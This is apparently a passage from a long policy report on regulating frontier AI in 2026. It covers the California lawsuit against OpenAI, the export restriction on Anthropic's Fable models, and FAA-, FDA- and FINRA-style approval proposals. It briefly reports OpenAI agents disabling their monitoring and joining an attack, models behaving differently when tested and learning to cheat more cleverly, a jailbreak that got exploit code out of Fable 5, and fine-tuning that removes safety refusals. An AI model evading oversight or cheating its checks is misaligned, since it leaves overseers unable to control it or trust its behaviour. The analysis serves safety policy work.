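On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified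 (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so losses of control that the complaint mentions, the two named defendants would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count many more violations than that, but the order to change OpenAI's practices and the claim on its profits probably matter more to the company.

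The case for the lawsuit is that it covers questions METR had agreed not to ask, such as what OpenAI knew and whether it acted reasonably. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the figure of more than 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI told that office. It is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders, but the public had heard of only a handful of the incidents, and a voluntary system had not revealed the rest.

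The argument against suing is the one behind ICAO's rule, that people may disclose less if their disclosures can be used against them. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. The complaint cites OpenAI's later disclosures that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had published nothing would have given the state less evidence. Lawyers at other companies will notice, although the suit is too recent to know whether it has made those companies more secretive.

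Aviation manages this tension by keeping the two processes apart. Crash victims' families sue, and prosecutors sometimes bring charges. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, while Ethiopia was still investigating the second crash. But US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so witnesses need not fear that the board's conclusions will decide the case. Lawyers can still use the factual records and gather their own evidence, so the company gains no immunity.

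California's lawsuit would do less harm to candour if AI had a separate inquiry of this kind. The second of the two bills in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act of November 2026, would partly provide one. Its board would have no enforcement powers and its reviews would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. These limits alone would not stop an attorney general from quoting a review in court, so Congress would also need to pass a rule like the one that protects the NTSB's reports.

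## Government gates for AI models: the Claude Fable restriction and the calls for an FAA or FDA for AI

California wants a court to judge OpenAI after the damage is done, whereas aircraft and drug makers have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a product. No US agency has that power over AI models, but for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect against Anthropic's two newest models.

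### From an executive order to a shutdown

By the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some models by agreement with their developers. It had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024, and in May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials had reason to want more oversight after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft order would have made vetting compulsory, and that President Trump walked away in May from a draft with a 90-day review.

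On 2 June he signed a milder order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

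Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

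A report by Amazon researchers triggered the restriction. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the exploit code. A senior official, however, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

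On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the restriction is harder to explain.

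OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, as officials had requested. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

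### A standard that nobody could read

The Commerce letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet barred foreign nationals of every country and did not say which military use it feared.

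It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or code, and the government has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that a rival can use enough replies to train a copy, which is known as distillation. However, the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can recover the source code from it with enough work. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

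The technical standard was also unclear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials described their evidence only verbally. The company understood that officials had learned of one narrow jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks only a little of what they block. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

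Simple arithmetic supports Anthropic here. Suppose that 200 million people use a model, that one in 100,000 makes a serious attempt to get round its safeguards, and that each of those 2,000 people has a 1 in 500 chance of finding some narrow jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 0.98

so a rule that nobody may find any jailbreak would condemn almost every popular model. The government may have known more than it told the company, and the Amazon report did expose a gap that Anthropic then closed. But a usable standard has to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

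Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. A weakness of that measure is that whenever one company releases a more dangerous model, the same jailbreak of any other company's model scores lower.

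Much of the rest has stayed private. Commerce did not publicise the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time. Commerce's letter partly restoring Mythos 5 mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards" without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Members of Congress protested on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that the order looked like a significant new use of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of those controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

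The voluntary framework is not public either. The White House finished it in August and still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. There is a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but it does not apply to the pass mark. Anyone can look up the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or the FDA's usual 2.5% error limit for drug trials.

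### An FAA, an FDA or a FINRA

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, set out the plan that comes closest to a licence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in June that the company had until then asked only for transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the worst risks would take and early rules might have missed them. Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, for four risks:

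- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. The testers could be a federal agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei models this on the FAA, though his proposal copies the agency's power over release more than its method. FAA engineers agree requirements with the manufacturer during design, whereas Amodei's testers would mostly examine a finished model.

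*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process that follows the FAA's more closely. A developer would need to get permission before training a large model and submit an estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for use.

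Other proposals are modeled on the FDA, including *Safe Before Sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The FDA's method mainly adds staged exposure, as in drug trials. The GPT-5.6 preview was an informal version of this, but nobody published in advance what the preview would measure or what result would stop it.

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a third model for regulating AI, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In his version for AI, described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the labs would fund the body and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Labs would at first submit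 models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the idea within a day, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. By 20 July the administration was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

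By September the labs were planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) adds that it would lack government oversight, the part of the FINRA model that gives FINRA its authority. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026), stresses that the SEC must approve FINRA's rules. Le360 also reports that a private body would need an act of Congress, partly to protect its members from charges of running a cartel. Even with an act, its powers might not survive in court. Law scholar Kevin Frazier examines that question in a paper, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*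 (2026).

At the end of September, the administration settled for promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" covering independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as sticking to self-regulation.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power to stop a release | Position in December 2026 |
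|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's FAA-style law | A federal agency, or private testers it authorises | Yes, for the four risks | Still a proposal |
| *Certified Safe* | The developer, with the regulator checking | Yes, before training and before release | Still a proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Its own experts | None at first, then a condition of sale | Three labs hope to launch a version by early 2027 |
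| The June order's framework | Federal agencies | None | Agreed in August |
| The September commitment | Auditors the companies hire | None | Auditors due by 31 December |

### Whether AI suits approval

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, examined whether approval regulation would suit AI. They defined it as a system in which a firm must run certain experiments and its licence depends at least partly on the results. Such a system works only when the product is identifiable, the firms are known, the risks are measurable, and the regulator can see the tests and enforce limits. They judged that frontier AI would be a poor fit if lawmakers simply copied the FDA, but that better testing methods could help. Two years later, the fit looks better for models that run only on their developers' computers, but not for models that anyone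 can download.

Drug regulators approve a molecule for a stated use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Commerce restricted both because of a weakness in Fable's safeguards. It therefore makes sense for regulators to approve a model together with its safeguards and its permitted users. By that definition, Anthropic's new classifier made Fable a different product, although the underlying model had not changed. Regulators could agree on routine changes like this in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

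Customers change models too. Many developers let them fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. No regulator could examine every variant. If customers made 10,000 of them and one team took 30 days over each, the work would last

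10,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 820 years

The regulator could instead approve the developer's procedure for screening customers' examples and checking the results, and test the most dangerous variant a customer could cheaply make.

That works only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so users can run it without any classifier and fine-tune away its refusals. A regulator would have to test it with every safeguard removed, and could not collect every copy if it later reversed its approval. Drugs are easier to recall. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what remained, and they recovered 234 gallons.

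Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the firms at the top of the market are easy to identify. Regulators would usually identify them by the computing power used in training, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model just above today's threshold would take only a ninth as much computing in two years, and the new model would escape the rules. The NSA's test avoids this problem by measuring ability directly, though only for hacking.

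Foreign firms are a harder problem. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it is made, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit. The Fable restriction ran into this problem because Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests. Removing Fable therefore did not remove the ability that had worried officials.

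Carpenter and Ezell feared that nobody could estimate even roughly how likely AI's harms were. This is less true of hacking than it was, because testers can count the flaws a model finds and check that each one is real. It is still true of biological weapons, where experts disagreed widely about how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, and even more so of loss of control. Even good tests measure only what a model can do, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and what defences they meet. The harm may also fall on people who gain nothing from the model. A patient can weigh a cancer drug's dangers against the chance of living longer, but hackers may use an AI model to break into a hospital that has never used it.

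Restrictions now seem easier to enforce on hosted models than on drugs. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable in one evening, whereas Merck could not have removed Vioxx from two million medicine cabinets that quickly. But the control was crude, because Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners and Americans lost the models too. To admit some users and refuse others, a regulator would have to require developers to check identities. It would also need to know about stolen copies and models that a company uses only internally.

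### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The remaining condition is that the regulator can see the tests. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can test in private, repeat a test until the result looks good, and use a model for months before outsiders know it exists. *Certified Safe* puts this internal use first among the obstacles to approval.

On 12 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had it. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire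 (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

This improves on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which three people had six days at OpenAI. Someone who works in the building can hear about a worrying result before a release and ask to see failed tests as well as successful ones. The freedom to publish matters just as much. A right to request delays matters because Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, and at that pace a report published two months late describes a model that is about to be replaced.

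Anthropic compared the METR evaluators it hosted to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change, and they can demand records by law. The METR evaluators have none of these powers and stay only as long as Anthropic wants them. Boeing's delegated engineers, by contrast, could make official findings for the FAA but owed their jobs to Boeing. Evaluators at AI companies work for independent organisations, but no release depends on their findings.

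On 3 December the companies that signed the September commitment agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have independent board members review their compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January date. The companies will write the standards and choose their auditors themselves. Accounting had a similar weakness, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. Amodei's plan would have the government inspect private testers of AI, but the September commitment, as Duball and CNA describe it, assigns no one to inspect the auditors.

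### Objections and replies

The Fable order is the best evidence opponents of government gates have that officials would abuse them. Before the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that letting officials help choose a model's first users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

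Anthropic replies that the trouble came from using the wrong law. It supports a power to block unsafe models if Congress creates a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, and Amodei asks for specific protection from political favouritism. This argument is persuasive about the June order, because Commerce could hardly have issued it under a statute that required published reasons and allowed a quick appeal. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk under such a statute, and opponents can reasonably doubt that officials would always do so impartially. Without a statute, however, those officials keep the powers they used in June.

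Another objection is that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the August framework, which the White House had discussed with the industry's leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, does not think a small group of companies should define the rules for everyone. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics, which answers the complaint about cost. But he also told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", and if only the largest labs can earn it, they gain an advantage over their rivals. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public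 oversight. An independent board majority and public funding would help, but the strongest protection would be a government agency that can reject the body's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

Delay has a cost as well. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 by 69 days, so a 30-day review would take up

30 ÷ 69 ≈ 43%

of the time between versions. The FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is about ten months from filing, and at this pace four newer versions of a model would appear in that time. Delay also hurts defenders, who lost Mythos 5 when the government removed it. The reply is that a review can overlap with the developer's own testing, and that small updates may need only a brief check. That seems manageable at 30 days. It would be much less so if reviewers were scarce and a queue formed, and Frazier argues that the government currently lacks the capacity to detect these risks or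 judge the labs' remedies.

The last objection is that a pass would give false confidence. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and companies rarely state what result would make them hold a model back. Fable is an example. Before its launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours with Anthropic trying to break its safeguards, and Anthropic released it after seeing their results. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted it. Either the testers had missed something serious or the department overreacted to something minor, and in both cases the testing had failed to predict the government's decision.

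Supporters of approval can answer that no regulator treats approval as proof of safety. The FDA expects to learn of more harms once a drug is on sale, and a test that catches some dangerous models is worth having if officials keep watching the ones that pass. This argument depends on officials acting consistently on what they find later. That would be easier if they had written down, before the first test, which results would keep a model off the market and which later discoveries would justify a recall.

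## What the cases share and where they differ

Officials could write such a list for a drug fairly easily, because they know which molecule they approved, roughly how its harms will appear, and how to get the remaining stock back from pharmacies. All of this is uncertain for a frontier model. The table compares five kinds of product on the seven properties that caused the most trouble in the cases so far.

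| Property | Airliner | Space Shuttle | Drug | Learned medical software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | Aircraft type | Each launch | Molecule, for a stated use and dose | Device, with any agreed plan for changes | Not settled |
| How long the design stays fixed | Years, often decades | A few flights | As long as it is on sale | Months | Weeks or months |
| Whether failures are independent | Mostly, if parts are well separated | No, all boosters had the same joint | Mostly, from patient to patient | No, hospitals run the same version | No, copies share every weakness |
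| Same behaviour when watched | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Adversary | Seldom | No | Seldom | Possible | Constantly |
| Whether harm can be stopped | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Not after launch | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by switching it off | Quickly if hosted, never if the weights are public |
| Worst failure | Hundreds of deaths | Seven deaths | Tens of thousands of injuries over years | Many wrong diagnoses | Unknown, possibly millions of deaths |

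### What the table means for assurance

The first two rows determine how long evidence stays useful. Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber (2025), in *To Certify or Qualify AI*, point out that aviation approves aircraft and pilots differently. An aircraft's certificate stays valid as long as the aircraft is maintained, and only a major alteration requires a new approval. Pilots must pass tests every year because nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has changed. Examiners can test a pilot on only a sample of the endless situations that might come up.

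They leave open which method suits AI, and ask whether a given system is a tool or a teammate. A frozen network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway is close to a tool. A frontier model working as an agent is more like a pilot, with the advantage that its developer knows exactly when it has changed and can retest it then. But a developer that releases a new version every ten weeks is in effect replacing the pilot with a new one each time. If Downer is right that airliners are safe largely because their designs change slowly, a model's good record is weak evidence that its successor is safe.

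The table's row on independence matters because it affects how much evidence each additional case provides. One patient's reaction to a drug does not alter the next patient's chances, so a trial of 3,000 people provides 3,000 pieces of evidence. Copies of a model, however, share their weaknesses. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and all 1,000 will almost certainly never fail together. If one shared weakness causes the failures, all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is concentrated in rare, large events.

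AI models and people can both behave differently when watched. Pilots fly more carefully when an examiner is in the cockpit, so airlines also study data recorded on ordinary flights. Monitoring a model in real use similarly shows how it behaves outside tests, but models can also adapt to the monitoring. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

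Aviation leaves hijackers out of its fault trees and relies on airport security and the crew to deal with them. AI developers cannot separate attacks from ordinary failures as easily, because attackers use the product through the same text box as everyone else.

In aerospace and pharmaceuticals, the worst failure is limited in scale. An air crash cannot kill many more people than the aircraft carries, and a drug injures people one at a time, which leaves time to notice the harm. These limits allow both industries to learn from their disasters and carry on. No one has demonstrated a comparable limit for frontier AI models.

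### A hazard that leaves no record

Compare a steady hazard that kills 1,000 people every year with a rare one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million. The expected deaths from the rare hazard are

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year

the same as from the steady one. After 20 years the steady hazard has killed 20,000 people. The chance that the rare one has killed nobody is

(1 − 1/1,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

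or 98%.

Investigators of the steady hazard have many cases to study, and if they find a remedy that halves the deaths, they will see the improvement within a year. A remedy that halves the yearly chance of the rare hazard only raises the chance of 20 quiet years from 98% to 99%, so nobody could tell from the record whether it had worked. Nor could anyone tell from the record how bad the hazard was. At 95% confidence, 20 quiet years rule out only a yearly chance above about 14%, or 140,000 expected deaths a year. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quiet years.

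The rare hazard also makes it harder to weigh benefit against harm. Suppose the product behind each hazard saves 2,000 lives a year, or 40,000 over the 20 years. The product with the steady hazard saves 20,000 more people than it kills. The product with the rare hazard has a 98% chance of saving 40,000 people and killing no one, and a 2% chance of killing 960,000 more people than it saves. The average net gain is 20,000 lives in both cases, but with the rare hazard neither possible outcome matches that average.

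Averages serve the FDA well because it approves dozens of drugs a year, and its successes on some offset its mistakes on others. Nobody can offset a million deaths in this way. The two products are equally good only if expected deaths are all that matters and the millionth death is no worse than the first. It could be worse, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would have to respond. A regulator also needs the 1 in 1,000 figure to calculate expected deaths, and that figure cannot be estimated from 20 years without a disaster.

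Sceptics can object that nobody can check a frightening number against experience either. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the title refers to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe) urges readers to examine the supposed pathway to disaster and the mathematics behind it. Its two writers, who do not claim expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers on predictions of environmental catastrophe and have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. If the yearly chance of the rare hazard were 1 in 100,000, it would cause only ten expected deaths a year, and the next 20 years would probably look just as quiet.

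Both camps have examined the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that they did not see people as obstacles or aim at complete control. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The Breakthrough writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but agree that software need not be self-aware to do terrible damage. The break-in is better evidence than any number of years without an incident, because it shows that several steps on the pathway to a takeover are possible. It does not show how likely the two steps that did not happen are, and most of the disagreement is about those.

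### Reducing a risk somewhere else

People can reduce a risk at a point other than its source. Krueger and Szajnfarber followed people and equipment in aviation and medicine through five stages, from concept to monitoring, and listed 13 risks with who reduces each one and when. A pilot may fall ill in the air, but the FAA reduces that risk long before the flight by setting medical and training standards. Two drugs that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and because neither manufacturer controls what else a patient takes, a doctor or pharmacist has to catch the combination. Krueger and Szajnfarber conclude that people can often reduce AI's risks outside the model too, and observe that researchers concentrate on developing the model.

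The findings are preliminary, and the list does not measure how much each control achieves. It also lists the FDA as the only control on the risk of an ineffective drug, although the company runs the trials. A more serious limit is that most of the people who catch these risks have licences. Pharmacists and air traffic controllers train for years, and pilots retake their tests, but someone who connects a chatbot to a company's payment system may have had no training.

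Few people check such connections either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of system integration audits, finds that risks arise where AI systems are joined to other software, but expectations for auditing whole systems are still underdeveloped. Auditors often lack the information, resources and technical evidence they need.

### Whether complex systems must fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no set of safeguards would be enough. He wrote the book after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. There, a valve stuck open, a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed, and they cut the emergency cooling water because the reactor seemed to have too much. Perrow blamed complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, combined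 with tight coupling, in which one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He thought society should abandon nuclear power but could keep air travel and improve it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few disasters, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that people in these organisations trained constantly, checked each other's work, paid close attention to small errors, and usually let whoever knew most make the decision in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who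 sees a danger can stop aircraft from landing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone was running a test tape. Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow.

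Neither theory is easy to refute. After a disaster, a supporter of high-reliability theory can say that the organisation was not reliable after all, and Perrow's supporters can attribute a long clean record to luck. Such a record cannot settle the matter, because a hazard may be too rare to have appeared in it. Nancy Leveson has criticised both theories for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. MCAS, for example, reliably did what Boeing had specified, but the specified behaviour was dangerous.

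The theories are more useful as sources of remedies. OpenAI's agents interacted through a channel nobody had planned, and hundreds joined the attack soon after it began, as Perrow would have expected. Limiting what agents can send each other, or making them wait for approval before touching outside systems, would loosen the coupling. The Berkeley researchers would have noticed that one OpenAI team saw the warnings in May and another repaired the damage in July without understanding them. Better communication takes less work than redesign, but it will help less if agents work much faster than their supervisors.

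### The ground stop of 13 November

Air traffic control failed badly in November 2026. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had first tried to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and a technician returned on 13 November. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports a preliminary account from the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. He said a fault on the main fibre-optic line interfered with the router's set-up, the technician went ahead anyway, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network.

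L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, and a report by the router maker Cisco both said the two could work together if properly integrated, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Under both explanations, the problem was in how the routers were joined.

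A senator asked why this had happened after 68 installations without incident, AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. By the rule of three, 68 successes rule out only a failure rate above

3 ÷ 68 ≈ 4.4%

so one failure in the next few dozen installations should not have been a great surprise.

The disturbance reached 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude traffic control centres. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the agency stopped departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. and let them resume at 8:15. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and controllers and pilots landed them safely. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days (The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*).

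Engineers call this graceful degradation, in which a damaged system loses some performance but keeps its most important function. The FAA accepted delays to keep aircraft apart. With departures stopped, each landing left controllers with fewer aircraft to manage. They also had other ways to reach pilots. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists backup and emergency radio frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from the control tower, which a pilot can acknowledge by rocking the wings.

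Chance also helped, because part of the radar and radio coverage survived. Backups in the same network have failed together before. In Dallas in September 2025, two cut cables disabled the primary and secondary data paths, according to American Airlines (CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*). Earlier that year, in the spring, controllers of Newark flights lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds, and the FAA then cut arrivals there from 38 or 39 an hour to 28 (ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe*). In November, the network behaved much as Perrow described, with one router in Arkansas disturbing radar across the country. The controllers performed as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped.

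An aircraft is safe once it is parked on the ground, and its crew can get it there without a network connection. Switching off a chatbot is about as safe, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in one evening. Switching off a model would be less safe if a hospital or power company depended on it and the staff no longer knew how to work without it. Such organisations could rehearse a day without AI, as pilots practise landing with an engine out.

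### Preparing for failures that get through

The ground stop is a small example of resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. RAND proposes making it the central goal of AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that work even when a dangerous model is in the wrong hands. Making models behave as intended is only one part of the overall defence.

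Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because the weapons need enriched uranium. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that restrictions give defenders at most a few months before rivals catch up. It recommends that defenders use those months to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. The essay also requires stronger justification for interventions that act on anticipated harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order against Fable did all three.

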